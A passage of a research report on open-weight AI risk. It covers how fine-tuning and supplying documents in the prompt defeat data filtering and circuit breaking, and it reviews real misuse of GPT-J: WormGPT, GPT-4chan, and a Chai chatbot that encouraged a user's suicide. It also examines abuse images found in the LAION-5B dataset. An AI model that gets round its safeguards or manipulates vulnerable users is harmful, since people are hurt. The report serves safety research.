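For comparison, they attacked an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, one of the best existing methods. Circuit breaking is a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal states whenever it processes text on a forbidden subject. Before any attack, it worked about as well as filtering, and better on multiple-choice questions. But a small amount of fine-tuning returned the protected model to the level of the unprotected one. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles also removed the protection, so a user could remove it by accident. Shone and Dunlap's finding that most methods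 of this kind appear to hide knowledge may explain why.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't raise their scores. Fine-tuning on the WMDP documents did, but even after 10,000 steps they still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model. The attack was harsh in one respect, because the test questions came from the same body of papers as the fine-tuning documents.

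EleutherAI calls this tamper resistance. It uses a separate term, tamper robustness, for surviving any amount of fine-tuning on good data, and it doesn't expect filtering to achieve robustness. It hopes resistance is enough to stop people who have little data.

Getting the right data may be an obstacle for attackers, but computing power isn't. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. By contrast, WMDP's documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably require scarcer expertise. But nobody knows how large or how good an attacker's collection would have to be. If a few hundred well-chosen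 documents were enough, filtering would delay attackers much less than one would expect from the 300-million-token figure.

A team's test of its own defence also calls for caution. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples, yet even the best last only several hundred steps when other people attack them. The Deep Ignorance team both built and attacked its models. It used more steps than any earlier study it could find, and filtering might not fail in the same way as the methods that failed, because it works differently. Still, a serious attack by outsiders would be stronger evidence, and EleutherAI has asked for one. To make this possible, it released 18 models, some with filtering, some with circuit breaking and some with both, but withheld the text that the filter had removed.

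### Giving the model the answer

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if it can look that information up. To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance when they were given only the question, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the abstract.

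With circuit breaking added, a filtered model did badly even when it was given the abstract, and it was harder to attack with worked examples in the prompt. But circuit breaking was still only fine-tuning. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents and then supplied the abstracts, every defence tested failed, alone or in combination.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude write two false versions of the WMDP documents, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and the other with blatant nonsense about cell biology, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because any text that sounded like biology helped them exploit patterns in the test.

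### What other developers found

Anthropic published its own study of filtering soon afterwards and reached a similar conclusion by a different method. But OpenAI's safety report on gpt-oss found that the filtering the company tried was ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely say how much text they removed, so it is hard to find out why one attempt worked and another didn't. O'Brien has also said that the results are hard to reconcile. A filter may appear to work on a 6.9-billion-parameter model and fail on a larger one that learns more from each document. EleutherAI wanted to measure how the effect changes with model size, but by early 2026 it hadn't been able to get the computing power.

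How well filtering works also depends on the type of harm. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, which sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because toxicity is a tendency, and a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive. It may also need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. Scientific knowledge is more exact and comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter has specific content to remove. Casper and colleagues find that the published results mostly fit this pattern. Filters have worked for whole scientific domains, but have failed for toxicity and for some very narrow scientific topics. The explanation is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation.

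Some readers of Deep Ignorance doubted that filtering could keep a more intelligent model ignorant. They argued that a model with a general understanding of chemistry and biology could work out the missing parts itself, and that preventing this would mean making it worse at science or reasoning. The 2025 models were too weak to settle the question. Casper and colleagues list it among their open problems, asking whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered training data.

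Another argument, which circulated in online discussions in early 2026, was that a developer with a good enough monitor on a model's conversations wouldn't need a filter. Even with a perfect filter, the model could still find dangerous information on the web, so the developer would need a monitor or some other way to stop it from using what it found. This is a reasonable case against relying on filtering in a closed model, where a company can watch what people do. But as O'Brien pointed out at the time, users of an open model can remove the monitoring and get at whatever is in the weights. The filter is then one of the few safeguards left, although it doesn't stop the model from finding dangerous information on the web.

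Filtering might still be useful to companies that keep their weights private. O'Brien suggested that a company could train one filtered model for nearly everybody, then continue training a copy on the removed material for biologists who had registered in advance. This would spare most users the risk while still giving the knowledge to the few who need it for legitimate research. An open group would probably find this harder to do, because somebody would eventually leak the second model.

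### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried that the paper had been too optimistic. It had reported the attacks that succeeded but emphasised what filtering could do. He now thought it should have emphasised that filtering is not enough for an open-weight model, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt.

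O'Brien also withdrew an assumption made in a footnote to the 2025 paper. It said that when an attacker can connect a model to a search tool, the model probably offers only "limited uplift", or little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool without it. O'Brien said that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026 he had many Claude agents running his experiments day and night, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to program. By then, the footnote was no longer in the main text of the paper that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

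His own example comes from software, where an agent can do nearly all of the work itself. Biology involves laboratories and physical skill, so the uplift there may be smaller. But he was right to drop the assumption, because a model that can understand a paper, choose between methods and correct mistakes helps even someone who already has the paper. However, Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, so a model with little knowledge of a field may also be bad at looking things up in it. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

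O'Brien expected aggressive filtering to work for a while but fail as models became more capable. He thought a lasting solution would be a model that doesn't learn the dangerous material and can't reason about it when someone supplies it. This, he thought, needed new scientific ideas more than larger versions of known methods, and open-weight developers had barely begun to fund the research. He still wanted them to succeed because he thought open models were valuable to outside safety researchers.

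### Moonshot's filtered model

O'Brien worried more that companies would treat filtering as a complete answer. His example was Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that introduced the model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters story, Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related material from the model's training text and from its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error.

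Moonshot then tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. If the score is the share of tasks completed, filtering doubled the failures, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still did better than its predecessor. O'Brien thought these results were weak and that the headline claim that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability obscured this. The scores are also for the model as Moonshot trained it, before anybody had fine-tuned it to hack.

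The smaller effect isn't surprising. Hacking has much more in common with ordinary programming than dangerous virology has with the rest of biology, and Moonshot AI was trying to preserve the model's coding skills. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances in coding". In 2025 O'Brien had hoped to find out whether a filter could separate hacking from ordinary programming. He expected this to be difficult, but he had also expected filtering to be difficult in biology.

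Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This resembles Leahy's rule at EleutherAI against exceeding the state of the art, and neither sets a fixed limit.

One commenter on O'Brien's post thought that companies which advertise their filtering mostly release poor models, so the quality of the filter hardly matters. O'Brien replied that K3.1 Pro was too capable to dismiss. The commenter answered that the weights Moonshot eventually published might be worse than the model it was showing off. Outsiders can check this by running both. Another reader raised a better objection, asking which companies regarded filtering as a robust solution, since few open-weight developers seemed to discuss it at all. O'Brien's only example was Moonshot, which claimed to have reduced the model's offensive ability, not to have made it safe. His complaint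 that developers have invested in little besides filtering is easier to support.

### Other ways to limit misuse

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer, several of which concern measurement. A developer who tests a model only as released can't know what it will do after a malicious user retrains it, but most technical reports on leading open models don't include tests of maliciously retrained versions. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. A standard test would have to cover both fine-tuning and other ways users can alter a model, such as merging it with another model or deleting parts of it.

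Developers can also release a model gradually. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai found that its GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A delay lets a company find and fix problems before release, but it doesn't make the safeguards last once the weights are out. A more restrictive option is to release most of a model and keep a few layers on the company's servers. This makes the model slower, and in experiments on small models attackers could easily reconstruct a small missing part. Nobody yet knows how hard that would be with a large one.

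After release, a developer can at best trace where its model has gone. Some researchers hide a signature in the weights, and others compare two models to tell whether one was derived from the other. Either technique could help a hosting site identify harmful versions of a known model, but can't detect copies that people keep private.

In May 2026 researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the result. They judged that careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model, which supports EleutherAI's choice of method. They also concluded that prevention isn't enough once weights are public, and gave much more prominence than the year before to protecting society when misuse does happen. Their proposals include fixing software flaws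 faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether the customer used a filtered model, an unfiltered one or none at all.

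## What misuse followed from the released language models?

EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021 with no safeguards. It had only been pretrained, so it would continue almost any text a user typed and had not been taught to refuse. Within two years, people had used it to build a chatbot for criminals, a bot that filled a message board with hate speech, and a companion app, one of whose users died by suicide. Other developers had worked further on the model in all three cases, so it matters what GPT-J itself contributed and whether another model would have worked as well.

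### WormGPT

In summer 2023 a seller who called himself "Last" began advertising WormGPT on HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, as an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with illegal work. Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about computer crime, traced the account to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He told the site that he had done about a third of the work on WormGPT, that roughly 200 people had paid for it, and that it had run on GPT-J since its launch. He had sold data-stealing software on the same forum a year earlier, so he was already involved in computer crime before WormGPT.

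Most claims about WormGPT's power come from people with something to sell. SlashNext, a security firm, asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Two readers of Krebs on Security thought the email had the usual signs of a scam. The seller told forum users that nearly all antivirus programs would miss WormGPT's malware. But he told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions).

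Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, studied 212 malicious services that ran on language models. They paid for WormGPT but never received access, and found other buyers on criminal forums with the same complaint. They also traced two cryptocurrency addresses that took in $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is far less than the €100,000 or more that 200 customers would have paid at the licence prices Krebs reports, which started at €500. The seller may have used other addresses, sold mostly cheap monthly subscriptions, or exaggerated.

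As press coverage grew, the seller began blocking subjects such as ransomware and drug trafficking, and in August he closed the service. According to *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a study of four criminal forums by the security company Sophos, his closing notice blamed the media attention. Some forum users said the service had been a scam. The last payment that Lin and colleagues found arrived about a month after the closure.

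GPT-J gave WormGPT fluent text and a model that didn't refuse. The seller said he had added a large dataset, which "allegedly" contained malware code and phishing templates, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. None of these investigations had access to the dataset. The evidence that WormGPT ran on GPT-J is the seller's word, which he gave more than once. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes what is evidently his closing notice, with the product's name removed. The notice says readers could get similar results by using GPT-J themselves. He was probably telling the truth, because a man selling subscriptions has little reason to say that his product rests on a free, two-year-old model.

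Sophos says it is unknown whether WormGPT helped with any real attack.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, documented his own misuse of GPT-J. He fine-tuned the model on posts from /pol/, a 4chan board where many users are openly racist and antisemitic. The posts came from 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Kilcher then ran bots that posed as people on the board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours, until users noticed that the same poster seemed to be everywhere.

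On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment, along with the model, which he called GPT-4chan. The model's documentation strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits, although Kilcher had used it that way in the experiment.

Several people objected on the model's Hugging Face page. KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, accepted that somebody might want to train such a model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. KCramer had entered four harmless prompts in the public demo, and three of the replies contained abuse or conspiracy theories. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wrote that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed a forum's users, many of them teenagers, to such material without their consent. Oakden-Rayner wanted researchers to have to apply for access to the model, as they do for some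 medical data.

Kilcher replied with the marginal-effect argument, asking for a concrete harm that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" could not have caused. The Gradient answered that the absence of a known victim days after a release means very little, and that anyone who downloads GPT-4chan is spared the work of making it, which had taken Kilcher about three months. Kilcher pointed out in turn that he had not released the code for the bots, and that most websites block automated posting.

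Kilcher's defence of GPT-4chan is awkward for EleutherAI, because if the fine-tuned model added little to what GPT-J could already do, then GPT-J already gave him most of what he needed. But he could have started from GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019. Its largest version is about a quarter of GPT-J's size and would have written less convincing posts. Still, users caught the bots mainly because they posted so much, so a cruder model might have caused much the same nuisance.

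Kilcher also claimed as a scientific result that the model slightly beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, when he ran it through EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness. The Gradient showed that this was less impressive than it sounded, because all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. A model could therefore improve just by losing some of what it had learned and answering more randomly.

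Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that he would have tried to talk Kilcher out of the 4chan experiment. Hugging Face at first left the model up because it carried warnings and staff had switched off the tool for trying it in a browser. After more complaints, the company rushed out a feature that restricts who can download a model, and soon blocked access altogether. By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

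On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement called "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported that 360 people had signed it by 5 July, including some at DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. The statement said that Kilcher's action "does not meet any test of reasonableness", because he had not set out to study or detect hateful speech. Kilcher had called it a prank. According to Fortune (2022), he also defended it by saying that it had got people talking about what happens when bots join a forum.

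This is the best documented of the three cases, because Kilcher published nearly everything. The effect of the posts on their readers is much harder to determine. He said that users of /pol/ expect vile language and were merely puzzled, which may be true of the regulars. The clearest harm came from people rather than from the model's posts. After criticising Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

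### The Chai chatbot

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, a father of two young children, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow gave the newspaper the chat logs and said that he would still be alive without the chatbot. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the chatbot told him that it loved him and that his wife and children were dead, and encouraged him to end his life. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he had become severely anxious about the climate about two years earlier and had withdrawn from family and friends.

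The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show that he would have lived without it. His widow was better placed than anyone to judge whether he would have.

Chai's founders told Vice that their model had started as GPT-J and that they had fine-tuned it several times. One of them, Thomas Rialan, said that "it wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model", because the company itself had made the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging. A paper that the company published the same month backs him up. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe three steps:

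1. They fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversations had made its replies bland.
2. They trained a second, smaller model to predict how engaging a reply would be. For data they used records of what the app's users had done. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back.
3. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several replies (four in one set of tests), and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

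This made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who kept coming back by more than 30%, compared with the fine-tuned GPT-J alone. Irvine and colleagues also tried training on requests for a different reply and on star ratings. All of these measure whether people liked a reply or kept talking, not whether the conversation was good for them, and the two can be very different for somebody isolated and in distress. It isn't publicly known which version of the chatbot the man used, so the second and third steps may not have contributed.

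Rialan's statement is more believable because it went against the company's interest. But it omits that GPT-J had no training in how to respond to a person in crisis, and that Chai released a product built on it to millions of people before addressing this. After the death, the company added a message offering help whenever a user raised the subject. Vice tested the new version and still got dangerous answers. In June, Chai published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), which names content safeguarding as one of its three "pillars".

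People have since died after confiding in closed models too. PolitiFact reports on a lawsuit by the parents of a Californian teenager who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells of a young woman who had instructed ChatGPT to act as her therapist. ChatGPT has far more users than Chai, so these cases can't be used to compare the two products' risks, but they show that this kind of harm doesn't depend on open weights. Open weights also didn't stop Chai from supervising its chatbot, since the company ran the model itself, recorded the conversations and could change the replies at any time. EleutherAI's model made it cheaper for Chai to get started.

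### What criminals used instead

WormGPT's seller said that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work just as well. Lin and colleagues found 14 commercial services of this kind and could directly identify the underlying model for four of them, all of which used OpenAI models.

| Service | When sold or reported | Underlying model | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J, according to its seller | Open |
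| BadGPT, XXXGPT | 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Closed |
| Evil-GPT, WolfGPT | 2023 | Older OpenAI models called Davinci | Closed |
| FreedomGPT | 2023 | Probably an altered Llama 2 | Open |
| Two later tools under the WormGPT name | 2025 | xAI's Grok; Mistral's Mixtral | Closed; open |
| WormGPT 4 | 2025 | Kept secret | Unknown |

The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes the two tools from 2025. By then "WormGPT" had become a brand name with no connection to GPT-J.

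Closed models did have one advantage, which was that their developer could withdraw them. When OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and a third service, DarkGPT, stopped working. EleutherAI could not have shut down WormGPT this way, no matter what it learned about the service's customers.

Users of the four criminal forums Sophos studied were not very interested in AI. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about it, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many users thought the criminal chatbots were overpriced jailbreaks or frauds. Sophos found only a few attempts to write malware with a language model, none of them novel or sophisticated. It warns that four forums don't represent all criminals, and that livelier discussions may go on in private.

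Hughes and colleagues studied far more material, 97,895 AI-related threads posted on criminal forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and later extended the period to July 2026. They sorted the threads by computer and read several thousand closely. Criminal chatbots attracted much excitement and many requests for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack with them or built working tools. Most criminals who got some use out of AI used mainstream products, often for routine programming, and often benefited because they could already program. AI had larger effects on spam, social media bots and some romance scams. If people had found a reliable way to turn novices into hackers, some would probably have advertised it, because sellers on these forums make their money that way, though the most successful may have kept quiet.

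*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, similarly finds that most of the discussion of AI concerned the preparation stage. Of more than 1,000 mentions of AI, only eight concerned carrying out a fraud or extracting the proceeds.

Security firms' reports are more alarming. Halcyon has warned that AI crime tools are surging on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026). Trellix found another "uncensored" service on sale, MessiahGPT, which promises ransomware, phishing kits and malware (Ticong, 2026). Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4 and got working malicious code, which is better evidence than an advertisement. It also counted more than 500 subscribers to the product's Telegram channel, but anyone curious can subscribe. Hughes and colleagues note that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The firms may nonetheless see attacks that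 nobody discusses on a forum.

Some more capable offenders have reportedly used leading closed models. Anthropic reported that an espionage group had used its coding assistant, which the company could monitor, to run ordinary hacking tools on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of these attempts failed.

GPT-J probably added very little to crime in 2023, because ChatGPT was better at nearly everything and criminals could get round its restrictions. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from image generators to be considerable.

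It's harder to be confident about the period before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. GPT-J had been available for 17 months by then, with few free alternatives for much of that time. Hughes and colleagues dropped every thread from before that month, and Lin and colleagues started collecting data only at the end of it. *All the Pieces Matter!* does cover the 58 months before ChatGPT. In that period, it finds some interest in AI among people preparing frauds, but no mention of AI in the two later stages. That is mildly reassuring about one forum and one type of crime.

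By late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the big chatbots were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Some turned to open models, because a jailbreak for a model on your own computer works indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the chatbot companies' safeguards do hinder criminals. They add that the open models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse results. The poorer quality of open models therefore helped limit their misuse, and that protection weakens as they catch up. GPT-J's record is not enough to determine how dangerous a much stronger open model would be.

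### Why the record is incomplete

Nobody monitors what people do with a downloaded model. Hugging Face could count the downloads of GPT-4chan, but the count doesn't show who downloaded it or how many more people got it from copies. Misuse of GPT-J is even harder to trace, because most of its users were doing something harmless and a spammer's download looks like any other.

Offenders rarely say which model they use, and the text it generates carries no label identifying it. People who sell criminal chatbots often hide the underlying model, as the makers of WormGPT 4 do. Lin and colleagues had access to several such services but still could not identify the model directly, so they had to train a classifier to guess it from the writing. Police investigating a fraudulent email would seldom have reason to do this.

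Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap, because they depend heavily on the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news reports. If no journalist hears about a case, it won't appear there. Mistakes get in as well:

- The Brussels Times blamed ChatGPT in its headline about the Belgian man's death but named GPT-J in the article.
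- The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) names GPT-J and then describes the chatbot as "ChatGPT-based".
- The AI Incident Database's *Incident 505*, on the same death, calls the chatbot a language model developed by Chai, and its description doesn't mention GPT-J.
- The AI Incident Database's *Yannic Kilcher* entry attributes GPT-J to OpenAI.

Someone using these records to count cases of harm could easily miss some that involved EleutherAI's models and could wrongly attribute some to OpenAI's models.

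The three known cases became public because someone chose to publicize them. Kilcher made a video, WormGPT's seller was looking for customers, and a widow went to a newspaper. A person who used GPT-J to write fake reviews or harass a former partner would have had good reason to keep quiet, and the victim could not have known which model was used.

How much a low count of known harms proves depends on how likely each kind of harm is to come to light. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack independently has a 1% chance of becoming public and being traced to GPT-J. The chance that none of N attacks is publicly traced to it is then 0.99ᴺ, which is 37% for 100 attacks and 5% for 300. An empty record is therefore compatible with hundreds of small crimes, and possibly thousands, since the true figure could be much lower than 1%.

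If GPT-J had helped someone shut down a hospital network or kill a large number of people, investigators would have looked hard for the cause. If they had a 90% chance of tracing each such event to the model, the chance of missing both of two such events would be only 1%. The lack of any such case in more than five years is therefore good evidence that EleutherAI was right about the worst outcomes, at least for models as weak as GPT-J. The same record is weak evidence about spam, petty fraud and harassment, the harms most likely to come from people who could never have trained a model themselves.

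## What was in the open datasets, and what harm followed?

Harm from open image models is much better documented than harm from GPT-J, because victims recognise themselves in fake pictures and charities count the images they find. LAION did not build these models, but its LAION-5B dataset was used to train Stable Diffusion, which became a favourite of offenders. In 2023 a researcher found that the dataset included links to photographs of real children being abused.

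### How LAION built the dataset

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web. Each entry also gives the image's caption and size, and a few computed estimates, such as how likely the image is to be pornographic. To train a model on the dataset, a developer runs a program that downloads the images from those links. LAION could therefore say that it had never distributed any images, although anyone who used the dataset as intended ended up with copies.

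LAION tried to remove illegal material by using CLIP, the model that matched images with captions, to compare the images with a list of words for unwanted content. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, said that some of the words were badly chosen. "Underaged", for instance, is a legal category that nobody trains an image model to recognise. LAION also ran a classifier that estimated whether each image was sexually explicit. It kept many of the explicit images and published the estimates with them, so that whoever trained a model could decide what to leave out.

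Thiel believes LAION could have caught every known abuse image if it had gone to a child-protection organisation while assembling the dataset. These organisations keep lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from known images. A developer can use the hashes to recognise a picture without looking at it.

Stable Diffusion's developers were the best-known users of the data. Google trained the first version of its image generator, Imagen, on its own data and the earlier LAION-400M. An audit of LAION-400M then found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google kept the model private. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it doesn't use LAION's data (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*).

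### What LAION knew beforehand

LAION's members had publicly discussed the possibility that its data contained abuse images. In 2021 a researcher asked on the group's Discord server how it handled illegal content. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that the group had tried to eliminate it, "but there's no guarantee all of them are out". He also guessed that distributing a link to such an image might be illegal. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) published the exchange. The exchange predates LAION-5B, so the group knew its filters might miss illegal images when it built that dataset, which was almost fifteen times larger than its predecessor.

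Vencu's remark was an honest warning about imperfect filters and doesn't show that anyone at LAION had come across an abuse image. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), Christoph Schuhmann told Bloomberg earlier that year that he was unaware of any but had not reviewed the data in great depth.

LAION was slow to act on specific warnings. In August 2022 somebody told Hugging Face, which hosted LAION-5B, about an entry that seemed to refer to paedophilia. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on the dataset answered that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, found another worrying caption and complained publicly. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images in the data and had found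 none.

That was less reassuring than it sounded, because hardly anyone could search properly for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the United States, searching for it is a crime, even for research, and most institutions are not allowed to view it to check a suspicion.

### Thiel's count

Champandard's tip led Thiel to investigate. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used several methods that did not require anyone at Stanford to view the images. He first ran PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, on entries that LAION's classifier had rated as probably explicit. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, verified matches. Thiel then looked for entries similar to the verified ones, and used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find images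 that nobody had catalogued. He also compared fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American charity.

The study covered more than 32 million entries, or about half a percent of the dataset. Press reports gave several different totals, and LAION later added its own:

| Number | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 3,226 | Entries that Thiel suspected of being CSAM |
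| 1,008 | Suspected entries that outside experts confirmed, with links that still worked in late 2023 |
| 1,679 | "Illegal images", given as a minimum in The Verge's report |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION removed in 2024, including the 1,008 |

The first two numbers are compatible, since the 1,008 confirmed entries are among the 3,226 suspected ones. The third comes from *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023). It may reflect a different stage of the checking, but it matches neither of the study's other counts, so the first two are safer to use.

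All these numbers are probably too low. About 30% of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked, and websites are more likely to take down abuse images than other pictures. Lists of known images are also incomplete. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found. If he meant the confirmed images, the true number would be roughly 2,000 to 5,000.

### Withdrawal and return

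LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. It expected to put them back in the second half of January, but didn't release a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, until 30 August 2024. The cleaned version has 5.5 billion entries.

LAION did this by comparing fingerprints it had computed for the original dataset in early 2023 with fingerprints supplied by others, so its staff never had to open a suspected link (LAION, 2024). The Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken offline, supplied more than 16 million fingerprints of images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. The matches from the three sources add up to 2,861, but LAION reports 2,236, presumably because 625 were duplicates. LAION also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had supplied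 because they might expose private information about children.

Publishing a corrected dataset can be dangerous because anyone who still has the old version can compare the two and find the removed links, which would give offenders a list of abuse images. For this reason, Thiel had come to doubt that anyone could clean the data safely. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries so that the illegal ones wouldn't stand out. It released a second, stricter version without most of the explicit images, and required people to state their affiliation before downloading either version.

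LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only for exact copies of material its partner organisations knew about. LAION calls it an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset linked to many thousands of abuse images, which is too strong. The image fingerprints LAION used match only exact copies of a file, and as Thiel had explained, any change to a picture, however small, prevents a match. They also can't find pictures that no organisation has catalogued. Even Thiel's list of 3,114 fingerprints produced only 1,714 matches.

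LAION also argues that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead by December 2023. This limited what people could download that month, but Stable Diffusion's developers had downloaded their images by 2022, when more of the links worked. The full count of 2,236 is therefore a better guide to what the model may have learned from.

### LAION's defence and Thiel's objection

LAION points out that it filtered the data and offered only links, and that a small non-profit can't clean up the whole web alone. It thinks open datasets are safer because anyone can examine and improve them. It also asks why about a thousand images already known to the authorities were still online more than a year after it collected the links. Some were on Reddit, Twitter and WordPress. Thiel suspects that many of those dated from before the sites began checking uploads.

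LAION also complained that it learned of the study from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that he did not contact LAION beforehand. The complaint is fair, since security researchers normally warn an organisation before publishing a flaw, and LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner. But Champandard had already tried the ordinary channels with little success.

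Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that a scrape of the whole internet should have been "confined to a research operation, if anything". At the time of the study, he thought websites should stop offering LAION's datasets altogether, though he said researchers might need to keep copies. Rich Skrenta, the head of Common Crawl, the web archive LAION had drawn on, said it was LAION's job to scan the material before using it.

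LAION had also said that LAION-5B was for research. The disagreement is about whether this was enough, because LAION let anyone download the dataset and Stability AI used it to make a commercial product. Re-LAION-5B has the same weakness. LAION strongly advises against using it to build products, but released it under the Apache licence, which permits commercial use.

### Harm to the people in the pictures

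Abuse images in a training dataset hurt the victims even if nobody misuses a model. Many survivors already know that pictures of their abuse are circulating, and LAION-5B caused developers around the world to download more copies without knowing it. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that no victim would have expected a machine to learn from their abuse. Some pictures appeared repeatedly in the dataset, which made a model more likely to reproduce a particular child's likeness.

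LAION-5B also contained private pictures that were not CSAM. Thiel found many sexual images that people had probably never agreed to share. One artist discovered medical photographs from her 2013 surgery.

LAION is directly responsible for part of this harm. The pictures were already online, but LAION gathered links to them and encouraged people to train models on them.

### Where the new images come from

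The second harm is that people use image generators to make new abuse material or sexual pictures of real people. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of sexual pictures of real adults to be considerable. Four groups contribute to this harm: those who assemble the data, those who train a model on it, those who release the weights, and those who alter the model afterwards.

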